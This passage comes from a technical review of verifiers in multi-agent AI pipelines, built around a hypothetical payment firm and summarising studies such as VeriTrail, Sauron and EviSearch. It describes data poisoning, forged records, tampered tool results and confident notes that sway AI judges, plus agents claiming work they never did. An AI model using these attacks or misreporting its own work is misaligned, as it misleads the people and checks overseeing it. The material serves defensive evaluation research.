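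Brown and colleagues compared the judges' reasoning with and without the note. In 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied but still marked the work as failed. The payment firm's analyst has no such evidence to check a false verdict against, so it may be easier to mislead.

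The note's effect depended on its phrasing. Stating that a fault was present moved the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, much more than asking it to check for the fault. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and a claim attributed to a domain expert had more effect than one attributed to an earlier model. A verifier's influence may therefore depend on how confident it sounds and what expertise it is said to have, as well as on its past accuracy. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful changes, but they also made the judges discard helpful corrections.

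Asking a verifier how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), models reported an average confidence of 0.91 when they stated it along with the answer and 0.87 when asked afterwards, and the confidence stated with the answer was no better matched to their accuracy. A developer can instead measure how often each agent is right on cases with known answers. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes a system that does this for a panel of models and weighs each contribution by Bayes' rule, the rule behind the odds calculation above. These weights are reliable only if new cases resemble the test cases, which is doubtful once an attacker chooses what the agents read.

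### When checking makes answers worse

A verifier that replaces answers can damage correct ones. *When Self-Verification Hurts* measures this by dividing each financial answer into requirements, the facts that a complete answer must state correctly. The recovery rate *f* is the share of missed requirements that a check puts right. The damage rate *d* is the share of satisfied requirements that it spoils. If a draft misses a share *m* of its requirements, the expected gain from the check is

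G(m) = mf − (1 − m)d.

The check breaks even when *m* equals d/(f + d). The table gives averages across three sets of financial questions and three open-weight models.

| Method | Recovery | Damage | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general check and revision | 8.1% | 6.7% | 3,417 |
| Majority of three reviews | 9.8% | 5.5% | 10,467 |
| Separate verification questions, then revision | 11.7% | 4.8% | 11,960 |
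| Claim-by-claim check with small edits | 13.8% | 2.4% | 8,240 |
| Selective, targeted repair | 14.6% | 2.1% | 5,343 |

At the rates in the first row, the general check breaks even on a draft that misses about 45% of its requirements. On a draft that misses only 20%, it would lower the share satisfied by 3.7 percentage points on average, because there are more satisfied requirements it could break and fewer missed ones it could fix.

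All these verifiers could see the evidence, so the information limit does not explain the damage. They sometimes checked the wrong thing. In one example, the draft put two correct figures from a company filing in each other's columns. The general check confirmed that both figures appeared in the filing and left the error in place. The verifiers also ran on the same model that wrote the draft, which may have made it harder for them to notice its mistakes.

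The selective method first estimates how much of a draft is wrong and leaves the draft unchanged if repair is unlikely to help. Otherwise, it directs the model to a particular relation and restricts what the model may edit. With Mistral-24B on FinQA, this raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.0%. Without the restriction on edits, accuracy fell to about 69.0%, lower than with no check. These results favour using an answer-only verifier to correct one figure rather than to rewrite a whole report.

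Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same break-even rule for repeated discussion between agents. If each round corrects a fixed share *f* of wrong answers and spoils a fixed share *d* of right ones, accuracy moves towards f/(f + d) from any starting point. With the general check's rates, this limit is about 55%, so a group that starts at 80% would get steadily worse. Real rates probably change from round to round, but a second or third check could still lower accuracy.

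### What a rejection can hide

A short verdict can also hide why the verifier gave it. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) changes a decisive verdict to "not enough information" if the model's supporting answers break any of several rules. That label can therefore mean either that the model found too little evidence or that it reached a decisive verdict, which the system overrode. An agent that sees only the label can't tell whether to search for more evidence.

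This ambiguity made a verification step useless in the system that Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built for *VIVA LA VIDA*. The system searched for a proof of an open mathematical problem about how much of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, checked each proposed proof, and all three had to approve it. If one of them failed to return a usable answer, the system recorded "not approved".

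Over three runs, 12 proposed proofs reached the verifiers, and none won approval. In 10 of the 12 cases, the Claude verifier had returned no readable output or hit a technical error. The system treated these failures as rejections and required all three models to approve a proof, so those 10 could not pass whatever the other two models concluded. Each rule is a sensible precaution, but together they left the verifier able to do almost nothing except reject. The records looked like ordinary rejections, so the operators received no warning.

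Requiring agreement did have a benefit. In three cases, the Gemini verifier approved a proof claiming to solve the problem and the GPT verifier rejected it, so a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution each time. No expert has determined which verifier was right, and the experiment cannot show whether a second check by the same model would have worked as well.

The rejections then entered the system's memory through a separate step that extracted lemmas, or intermediate results, from the proposed proofs and the verifiers' critiques. Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 came from critiques. One critique corrected a proof's arithmetic by pointing out that an equation gives 4/9, not 5/8. The system stored that sentence as an established result, with no record that it was part of a rebuttal. In the payment firm, the equivalent would be a verifier that writes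 "if the notice were genuine, the fee would be $7,200" and a memory that keeps only "the fee would be $7,200".

Later agents did receive these lemmas. Of 1,469 answers from the shared library, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one, and nearly all of those went to a run that had produced no critiques of its own and shared the library with the other runs. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this exposure led to worse proofs, and some of the lemmas were true but trivial. The other 69 lemmas also came from proofs that nobody had approved. Only the 24 had lost their context, so a reader of the library could not tell a refutation from a finding.

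### When a verdict is enough

For some checks, an answer or a verdict is all the next agent needs. If a program recalculates $7,200 minus $5,000 correctly, the analyst gains little from reading its working. Aksu's examples of verifiers include proof checkers and software tests. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so its approval is conclusive for the statement it checked. But a reliable check can still test the wrong thing, as happened when the company-accounts validator passed AMD's figures as NVIDIA's.

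A verdict is also short. The verifier may have to read a long contract to reach it, but the next agent receives only a word or a number, which matters most when that agent's context is already crowded. Tran and Kiela point out that their inequality compares a message with the full original context, while a real model may fail to use a long or noisy context well. A brief, accurate message can then be more useful to the model than the full text.

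Short outputs also offer some security. If the verifier may return only "correct", "wrong" or "unsure", an attacker who plants text in the folder can influence which word it chooses but can't pass an instruction or a persuasive argument to the analyst. If the verifier could also add a free-text explanation, the attacker could use it to pass either one.

A developer can also make the verdict binding, so that the analyst doesn't have to weigh it. A verdict of "wrong" then stops the payment until someone opens the contract. This suits a verifier that has read the genuine source and rarely rejects true claims. If the verdict is only advice, the next agent also has to trust it, and models differ in how readily they do. In a simulation by Wang and Mannby, a verifier that only stated the right answer protected two of the three models tested.

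## Verifiers that bring the source back

When an evidence-supplying verifier attaches the fee clause, the analyst no longer has to decide whose word to trust.

### The procedure

The verifier needs its own access to the original files, and it runs before the deciding agent uses the output.

1. Split the output into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
2. For each claim, search the original files for passages that bear on it. Notes and reports written by other agents do not count as originals.
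3. Copy the passages word for word, with the file and location of each.
4. Compare the claim with the passages.
5. Label the claim "supported" if the passages establish it, "contradicted" if they conflict with it, and "not verified" if the search found nothing or the passages don't settle the question.
6. Attach the passages and labels to the output and send everything to the deciding agent.

Suppose the payment firm's folder is clean, with no planted notice, and the reader makes three claims, one of them an invented fee.

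| Claim in the reader's report | Passage attached | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The fee is $7,200 | "The fee for the work is $4,200." (contract, clause 4) | Contradicted |
| Payment is due within 30 days | "Payment falls due 30 days after delivery." (contract, clause 5) | Supported |
| The supplier agreed to start early | None found | Not verified |

The analyst reads clause 4, uses $4,200 and finds the job $800 under budget. It can look into the early start itself or leave it out.

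In the earlier calculation, an analyst that trusted the reader at 0.9 and the verifier at 0.8 kept the wrong fee. Those two numbers matter much less once the analyst has clause 4. The reader's report is at best a copy of the clause, so it adds nothing about the fee. Even if the verifier had marked the $7,200 claim "supported", the analyst could have seen the mistake by reading the attached clause.

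Ordinary code can guarantee an accurate quotation by copying the text, but the analyst still relies on the verifier to open the right contract and find any later amendment. The analyst can't tell from the quotation alone whether the verifier did both.

### Tracing a claim through a pipeline

Comparing the final memo with the contract shows that the fee is wrong, but not which agent got it wrong. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a method for finding both the error and the agent that introduced it. The method needs a stored copy of every intermediate text.

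VeriTrail represents a finished run as a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows with no loops. Each node is a piece of text, and an arrow between two nodes means that a model used the first to produce the second. No arrows lead into the source documents or out of the final output. In the payment firm, the main path runs from the contract through the reader's report and the analyst's note to the memo.

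VeriTrail extracts the claims from the final output and checks each one by working backwards, starting with the texts that fed directly into that output. Code splits these texts into numbered sentences. A language model then picks the numbers of the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The code discards any number that doesn't exist and looks up the sentences for the rest, so the model cannot invent a quotation.

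A second model call labels the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". It receives the full text of every source document that supplied a sentence, but only the first model's summary of intermediate texts, because a sentence such as "He served as its CEO" can be ambiguous on its own. The quotations in the trail are always genuine, but some labels therefore depend on the first model's summary.

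The label determines which texts VeriTrail checks next. After "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it checks the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it checks the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case the model missed a relevant sentence. VeriTrail stops at the source documents, or earlier if the claim receives a set number of "not fully supported" labels in a row.

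If the reader invented the $7,200 fee and the memo repeats it, the walk looks like this:

| Round | Text checked | Sentence selected | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst's note | "At a fee of $7,200, the job is over budget." | Fully supported |
| 2 | Reader's report | "The fee is $7,200." | Fully supported |
| 3 | Contract | "The fee for the work is $4,200." | Not fully supported |

The selected sentences form the evidence trail. To locate the error, VeriTrail finds the last round in which the claim had full support and identifies the stage that supplied the evidence, which here is the reader's report. If the analyst had miscopied a correct report, support would have ended after round 1, and VeriTrail would have identified the analyst's note. If no round supports the claim, the error originated in the memo itself. VeriTrail cannot identify a stage when a claim never gets full support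 and some of its labels are inconclusive.

Microsoft's blog post about the method, *VeriTrail*, describes an error of this last kind from a system that answers questions about news articles. The final answer stated that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to sluggish car sales in China, but an intermediate answer had stated only that they "may also contribute." VeriTrail found no text that fully supported the stronger claim and attributed the error to the final answer.

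Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. People had labelled each claim as faithful to the sources or not. The table gives the result for books first and news second. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a method accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches.

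| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failure | 84.6% / 83.0% | 86.5% / 89.8% | 44.1% / 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three failures in a row | 83.6% / 76.3% | 70.8% / 55.9% | 75.6% / 84.5% |
| Retrieve similar passages, then judge | 76.5% / 74.0% | 69.8% / 57.5% | 39.6% / 66.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with all the sources | 60.8% / 57.6% | 31.2% / 70.1% | 33.7% / 29.4% |

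The two VeriTrail settings suit different uses. Stopping after one failure catches most unsupported claims, but about half of its flags are false alarms. That is acceptable at the payment firm, where a false alarm takes only a glance at the contract to check. Stopping after three failures gives more reliable flags but misses many more errors.

Retrieval was the strongest competitor even though it ignores the intermediate texts. On news, it came within about two points of the more patient VeriTrail setting. Giving a model the whole book worked poorly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed more than two-thirds of the unsupported claims. But both Gemini 1.5 Pro and the version of GPT-4o that ran VeriTrail are old, and newer models may read a long source more reliably.

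These scores measure only whether VeriTrail recognises unsupported claims. The human labels do not record where each error entered, so they cannot show whether VeriTrail identifies the right stage.

### Gathering evidence before judging

VeriTrail compares text with text. An agent that edits files or runs programs also leaves evidence in the state of those files and in its trace, which logs its actions and their results. Two verifiers from 2026 use both kinds of evidence.

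*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, which grades finished work against a list of criteria. A model called the investigator searches the files and the trace with small queries. For every finding, it must submit a claim and the exact location of the source. Code then retrieves the text at that location and, if the claim is an exact value, compares the two. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model judges it and sees only the claim and the retrieved passage, which should keep the investigator's reasoning from influencing it. A final step accepts a verdict of "met" or "unmet" only if verified claims support it, and each verdict comes with a list of those claims.

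In one example, an assistant had to save a report on a user's spending. The report put the Amazon total at $1,147, but the account data in the trace showed $1,832.48. Sauron marked the criterion "unmet" and listed both figures. A judge that saw only the report could not have found the discrepancy.

On 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks, Sauron scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of failed criteria found with the share of flags that were correct. Gandalf, which inspects files but not the trace, and Archipelago, which compares the files before and after the work, both scored 0.92. Autorubric, which reads only the agent's final response, scored 0.65. The full run cost $298 with Sauron, $388 with Gandalf, $2,058 with Archipelago and $76 with Autorubric.

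Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in 637 runs and compared each with a clean run. Some of the faults imitated an agent that claims to have done work it never did.

| Verifier | Faults caught | False alarms on clean runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric, given the full trace | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf, given the full trace | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
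| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |

The default versions of Autorubric and Gandalf did little better than chance, or worse, because many faults were visible only in the trace. With the trace, both improved greatly but still did worse than Sauron. They did especially badly when the agent's claims conflicted with the files, a fault a verifier can catch only by comparing the two.

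Sanayei and colleagues found that removing the trace from Sauron's input lowered F1 by 0.15, while skipping the verification of claims lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Most of Sauron's advantage therefore comes from reading the trace. The smaller gain from verification came entirely from claims that needed interpretation.

Sauron disagreed with the human labels in 65 cases. In 48 of them, it applied a stricter interpretation of a criterion than the human labelers did, a difference that good evidence can't settle. Only three disagreements were about the evidence itself. The tests were also narrow, since all the personal-assistant runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, and from the internal collection of Scale AI, where most of the researchers work.

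Sauron depends on people to write its criteria, but *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own. One model turns the agent's run into a graph of claims. Another writes the checks that the finished work must pass. It sees the task but not the agent's account, so an agent cannot lower the standard by describing an easier goal. A critic looks for ways that wrong work could pass every check or correct work could fail one. Three more models choose, run and review the tests.

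An ordinary program combines the reviewed results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" through "supported", "partial" and "unverified" to "refuted", so no model can award a pass. Crashes and unavailable tests never count in the work's favour. A requirement about the delivered files also needs a test on those files, because the agent's log alone doesn't show what it delivered. The output is a certificate containing the claims, the checks and the evidence, so another agent can repeat a test.

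Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical computing problems. That gave 445 traces. In 53 tasks the choice could not matter, because all five attempts had passed or all had failed. The comparison depends on the other 36:

| Method of choosing | Tasks credited, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 |
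| LLM-as-a-Verifier, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 28 |

LLM-as-a-Verifier scores the recorded attempts without testing the delivered files. With the Luna model, 77% of its scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so small differences decided its rankings. The certificates separated attempts more clearly, but the scoring rule may favour them. A method gets credit if any of its top-ranked attempts passes, and a system with five verdicts is likely to produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores. Their lead over the DeepSeek version is only about two tasks.

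A second experiment is closer to a pipeline because the verifier returned its findings while an agent was still working. The agent solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems, up from 8 without the verifier. It also solved 73 of 87 tasks on Terminal-Bench, up from 63, and 45 of 50 on CyberGym, a security benchmark, up from 37.

Evidence from the verifier helped an agent correct its answer to one FrontierMath problem. The agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for its numerical methods to detect, but the verifier refuted it by analysis.

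The verifier also made the work take roughly ten times as long. Sun and colleagues ran each task once per condition and did not give the plain agent the same extra time. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, if the agent tried to finish without a certificate, the system sent it back to work up to three times. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working longer. On Terminal-Bench, the plain agent solved six tasks that the agent with the verifier did not.

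The scores for VeriTrail and Sauron, and for Agent-as-a-Verifier's choice among recorded attempts, measure the quality of the verdict. They show that a verifier judges better after looking for evidence. They do not show whether a deciding agent does better with the passage than with the verdict alone. Testing that requires an experiment that varies only what the verifier passes on.

### When the search finds nothing

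When a verifier fails to find a supporting passage, it may have searched badly, or the passage may not exist. The systems label this case differently. VeriTrail labels the claim "not fully supported", and Sauron marks a criterion "unmet" if its budget runs out before it reaches a verdict. Agent-as-a-Verifier distinguishes "unverified" from "refuted".

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this choice. Its system fills a table with 133 facts from each published trial of treatments for a form of prostate cancer. Two agents independently extract every value, one by reading the whole publication and the other by searching it. A third extracts the values again before seeing their answers, then adjudicates. A separate verifier reads the page cited for a value and works out its own answer before comparing the two, because a number can appear on the right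 page but answer a different question.

Ahuja and colleagues tried two rules for values that the verifier could not reproduce. The first let the verifier's disagreement block the value, and the second passed the disagreement to the adjudicator as information. A value that survived with the disagreement unresolved entered the table with its quotation and a flag for human review.

| Share of all table cells, unless stated | Disagreement blocks | Disagreement informs |
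|---|---|---|
| Values dropped after a disagreement | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Correct values among those dropped | 53% | 50% |
| Cells corrected | 0.26% | 0.38% |
| Cells made wrong | 0.34% | 0.34% |

Blocking removed nearly three values per publication, about half of them correct, and made more cells wrong than it corrected. Supplying the same disagreements as information corrected more cells and made no more wrong. Ahuja and colleagues describe the increase as twofold, but by their figures it is about one and a half times. Either way, the net gain is at most about one cell in 2,500.

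The whole system was 91.7% accurate, slightly below the 92.3% of its search agent working alone, so the second reading did not improve automatic accuracy. Its value was in showing human reviewers which cells to check. A reviewer who checked the 15.6% of cells that the system flagged, and corrected every error among them, would raise accuracy to 95.2%. This figure is an estimate, because no clinician carried out the review and a language model scored the answers.

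Both rules dropped correct values about half the time, which is a good reason not to delete a claim just because a search failed. The analyst should receive "not verified" with a list of the files the verifier searched. The analyst can then hold the payment until someone opens the contract, and the reader's figure stays available in case it was right.

### Shortened records

A verifier often has only a summary of what happened, especially after delegation. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how much this matters. They took recorded runs from four benchmarks and hid part of each record in one of three ways: merging several steps into one, replacing a stretch of work with a delegated task and its result, or shortening the earlier history. Seven models, using four methods, then judged the full and shortened records of the same runs.

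The table shows how often a verifier that had judged the full record correctly gave a wrong verdict, or none, on the shortened one.

| Method | Steps merged | Work delegated | History shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 16.4% | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| Request hidden material if needed | 25.0% | 23.6% | 18.2% |
| Cite visible evidence, then judge | 34.5% | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| Cite evidence, judge, then audit the verdict | 49.3% | 50.2% | 30.7% |

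Direct judgement looks best in the totals, which count wrong and missing verdicts together. With merged steps, direct judges gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%, while verifiers that had to cite evidence gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. For the payment firm, a missing verdict is much safer than a wrong one, provided that someone responds by opening the contract.

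Letting models request the original did not reliably help. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed less often with this option than when judging directly, on every benchmark and with every kind of shortening. GPT-OSS-120B did far worse on one benchmark, where its failure rate rose from 15.1% to 55.7% with merged steps. The methods are not perfectly comparable, because each rate covers only the runs that the method had judged correctly at first.

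Giving verifiers the original worked much better. When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored the hidden part, the verifiers recovered 85.5% of the lost judgements and lost 5.2% of those that had survived. A smaller test with two models and two benchmarks separated the effect of the evidence from that of a second try. Asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23–33% of the failures, restoring only the names and order of the actions recovered 34–54%, and restoring the exact original recovered 74–83%.

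These results support step 6 of the procedure. A verifier should attach the passage by default, since many models don't request it when they need it. An exact quotation is more useful than a description. The pipeline must also keep the original files so that the verifier can restore passages from them.

### What a quoted passage cannot do

Some claims can be verified only by combining several passages. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a company that bought two start-ups in 2020 as part of an expansion into healthcare. One text may mention the first purchase, another the second, and a third the strategy. A verifier that tests each text separately will reject the claim each time. VeriTrail avoids this by judging all the selected sentences together, and it keeps evidence from any source document it reached early in the walk.

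Negative claims are even harder to verify. No clause in the payment firm's folder can prove that the parties never amended the fee, so the verifier has to search everything and report where it looked. A similar problem arises on TRAIL, a benchmark for identifying which of 21 kinds of error an agent made, because ruling out a kind of error can require reading the whole trace. On TRAIL, Sauron cost about twice as much as its competitors when they all used the same strong model.

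A passage is also useless as evidence if it comes from the agent under examination. One Terminal-Bench task asked for the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. The agent ranked the documents incorrectly, and Agent-as-a-Verifier confirmed the agent's answer by checking it against that ranking. A stronger model in the verifier's roles did not confirm this answer, but both models accepted another faulty result whose evidence came from a database the agent had repaired. In the payment firm, a verifier could make the same mistake by quoting notes that the reader had saved in the folder.

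Collecting evidence takes time. Agent-as-a-Verifier needed tens of minutes to certify an attempt that had taken about three minutes to produce. Sauron took about 30 seconds per run in the fault test, and EviSearch processes a publication in about five minutes. A developer can save time by checking only the claims that affect the decision, such as the fee and the due date.

Finally, unlike a one-word verdict, a quotation can carry an attacker's instruction into the analyst's context. Quoting one clause instead of a whole folder reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a single clause can contain a command.

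## Experiments that compare the two designs

The third experiment by Wang and Mannby comes closest to such a test, but only one of its three parts includes both designs.

### Giving the source to a misinformed aggregator

The first part simulates a short chain in which a live attacker tries to deceive a worker. The worker reports its conclusion to an aggregator, which gives the final answer without seeing the attack or the source. Five models from three companies served as the aggregator on 150 or 180 questions each, 780 in total.

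With an honest worker, the aggregators made no errors. When the worker was attacked, it accepted the falsehood in 757 runs, and the aggregator repeated it in 751 of them. Using a better aggregator hardly reduced the error rate, which ranged from 94.7% for GPT-5.6-sol to 98.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and was 96.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 had resisted direct manipulation, but they repeated the worker's errors as readily as the others.

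Wang and Mannby then added a verifier that gave the aggregator the original record. The attacker still deceived the workers as often as before, but the aggregators made no errors in 780 runs. The 95% confidence interval for their error rate has an upper limit of 0.47%. The aggregators could evidently judge the question well once they had the original record.

This part of the experiment shows that the source is enough to stop such a cascade. It had no answer-only verifier, so it does not show whether a correct answer without the source would also have stopped it. By the earlier trust calculation, that would depend on whether the aggregator trusted the verifier more than the worker.

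### Stating the answer or quoting the source

The second part, also a simulation, tested both designs against direct manipulation. A verifier that retrieved and quoted the source reduced harmful revisions to 0 in 180 for each of three models. A verifier that just asserted the right answer also protected two of the models, and did worse than the quoting verifier only with GPT-4o-mini.

In the only direct comparison, a correct answer usually worked as well as the source. The exception was an old model, and a larger simulation by Wang and Mannby suggests why it needed the source. They sent 13 models a message, supposedly from a peer or expert, that contradicted the right answer, and either withheld the source or left it visible. The table gives the number of harmful revisions out of 180 for seven of the models.

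| Model | Peer, no source | Expert, no source | Expert with citation, no source | Expert with citation, source visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 176 | 177 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 175 | 170 | 170 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 180 | 179 | 180 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 133 | 168 | 112 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82 | 118 | 121 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

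GPT-4o-mini deferred to the expert on almost every question without the source, but never did so with the source in view. A model this deferential may give a verifier's assertion no more weight than the attacker's. Across all 13 models, the expert's claim with a citation caused 1,161 harmful revisions in 2,340 runs without the source. With the source, it caused 90, all from GPT-3.5-turbo.

Pressure from the message doesn't account for all of that difference. Some models answered incorrectly without the source even when nobody contradicted them. Llama-3.1-8B did so on 105 of 180 questions, and the whole panel did so in 311 runs.

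A design between a bare answer and a quotation may also be useful. A retained rationale protected the more capable models against a fixed false claim even when the source was missing. A verifier that gives its reasons might therefore do better than one that gives only a result, though nobody compared the two.

Applying simulated results to real products is risky because models trust the same report more from a sub-agent than from a peer. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with false database entries. GPT-5.1 trusted the entries every time a tool returned them but never when they appeared in its prompt. A verifier that the orchestrator calls as a tool may therefore have more influence than a simulated one, including when it is wrong.

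### A quotation compared with a warning

For the third part, Wang and Mannby returned to a real harness, in which a sub-agent reads the store for the orchestrator. They ran each condition 40 times. The intervals below are exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

| Condition | Wrong answers | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15/40 | 23–54% |
| Sub-agent must quote the original record | 3/40 | 2–20% |
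| Verifier told only that the store may be unreliable | 1/40 | 0–13% |
| Orchestrator told to read the record itself | 0/40 | 0–9% |

Both the quotation and the warning clearly reduced errors (p = 0.0018 and p = 0.0005), and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.63). Wang and Mannby soundly conclude that the two are indistinguishable. They also conclude that suspicion alone is sufficient and that the quotation is not what protects the system, but 40 runs are too few to support this.

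The p-value of 0.63 matches a paired test in which the two conditions gave different results on four facts, three favouring the warning and one favouring the quotation. If the defences were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur 62.5% of the time (10 of 16 equally likely outcomes). Even a four-to-nil split would give a p-value of 0.125, so a test with only four disagreements could not have found a significant difference.

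If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, a rough 95% interval runs from the warning being 18 percentage points better to its being 6 points worse, so the data are compatible with quite large differences in either direction. If the true error rates are 7.5% and 2.5%, an experiment would need about 300 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The quotation condition was also a weak version of an evidence-supplying verifier, because the forgery had already misled the sub-agent that chose what to quote. A separate verifier with its own access to the files might do better.

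The result also does not show that evidence was unnecessary, because the genuine record was still in the store and a suspicious reader could compare it with the forgery. The warning may have worked by prompting that comparison. Suspicion helps a reader much less when a forgery has no visible faults, and even strong models accepted such a forgery in the earlier delegation tests. A warned reader might also reject genuine records, which counting errors under attack would not reveal.

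Other experiments have found warnings much less effective. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues planted false entries in a database that programming agents use to find out how a company's code fits together. When asked directly about the planted material, nine models accepted it in all 269 valid trials. More open-ended questions reduced acceptance to 3–55%. Telling the agents to distrust the data had no effect, but letting them compare it with a second source cut blind trust from 100% to 0–25%. A "blind devil's advocate" objected to true conclusions as often as to false ones, so its objections carried no information.

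*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) explains this limit by noting that a prompt for caution creates no new evidence by itself. The prompt can help an agent separate what it has confirmed from what a document merely asserts, but it can't reveal the right answer when no available evidence refutes the wrong one.

### What remains after a rejection

A warning or a verdict of "wrong" may persuade an agent to discard false evidence, but the agent still needs an answer. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving agents the same instructions and tools and changing only what the tools returned. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the correct answer.

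| What the search tool returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Genuine evidence | 44.8 |
| A misleading page first, then genuine evidence | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Wrong but plausible pages throughout | 9.5 |
| Off-target paragraphs throughout | 4.7 |

A verifier that rejects every bad page leaves this agent with no evidence, and the agent then scores about 22. It scores 39 when it receives genuine evidence after an early falsehood. The two attacks differ slightly, because the second contains only one misleading result, but the gap shows that even perfect rejection can achieve little when the model doesn't already know the answer.

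Zhang and colleagues also tested a verifier that repeated a search and accepted the result only if the answers agreed closely enough. At a high level of corruption, it rejected nearly all the bad results for Qwen2.5-7B and had no measured false acceptances, but the agent's answers improved only a little. The same method harmed Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 2.9 without evidence. A prompt warning that the tools might be unreliable helped modestly. Agents that expressed more doubt after the first search were more likely to fail, and they followed the false evidence despite their stated doubt.

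These models are small and old, but GPT-4o showed the same pattern. It scored 65.8 with genuine evidence, 52.7 with no evidence and 2.8 with off-target paragraphs. The fallback is even worse for the payment firm than for HotpotQA, because no model learned the fee in training.

### A verifier that has to find the answer

In the simulated test of direct manipulation, the verifier that stated an answer always gave the correct one. The test therefore measured whether a model accepts a correct answer when given one, but it did not measure whether a verifier can produce that answer.

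A verifier corrects an error only if it finds the truth and the deciding agent accepts its answer. If the verifier finds the truth in a share *r* of cases, and the agent accepts the correct answer in a share *a* of those, the verifier corrects a share *r* × *a* of the errors. In the simulation, *r* is 1. With *r* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.95, the verifier would correct only 57% of the errors, and it might reinforce some of the rest by confirming them.

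The first step can easily fail. When Claude Haiku 4.5 worked alone, the combined forgery misled it on most facts, so it would probably often state the attacker's answer if it were a verifier with the same files. Claude Opus 5 would do much better, but using it as the verifier would lose much of the saving from delegating to Haiku.

A verifier that supplies evidence also has to find the right passage. In one test, Rajpurohit and colleagues avoided this difficulty by checking answers against the original, uncorrupted passage.

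A verifier can also be confident without independent evidence. In the ranking task described earlier, Agent-as-a-Verifier checked an agent's answer against the agent's own faulty ranking and gave the false answer a score of 0.9998. When Sun and colleagues put a stronger model in the verifier's roles, it checked only what was in the log and the delivered file. The system then abstained because those facts did not establish that the ranking was right.

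Answer-only verifiers have an easier task in mathematics, because a reviewer can often work out the result from the problem alone. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) gave agents 31 problems and secretly replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. One of the verifiers was a fresh copy of the model that saw only the problem and the disputed result, not the solver's reasoning or the right answer.

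| Policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Compulsory review of the agent's own work | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are accuracy on problems where the false result reached the agent. Accuracy was higher when agents reviewed their own work than when they could call an outside reviewer, but they called the reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials, so the difference may not mean that self-review works better. All seven of those trials ended in a correct answer. Those errors may have been the easiest to notice, though, so the seven successes are weak evidence of how the reviewer would perform if every agent had to use it.

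The perfect score for compulsory review may be partly due to a second chance to read good data, rather than to careful checking alone. In 11 of the 55 trials with compulsory review, the agent simply repeated the same tool call. The repeat returned the true result because the experiment corrupted only one call.

### How much comes from checking

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, designed experiments to separate these two effects. Their agents answered questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A hidden program altered what a tool returned but left the table unchanged. For example, the tool might return $450,000 as Store A's revenue when the table gave that figure for Store B. The tool showed no error, but the agent could correct the mistake by rereading the table.

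The main comparison used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 118 tasks and four methods:

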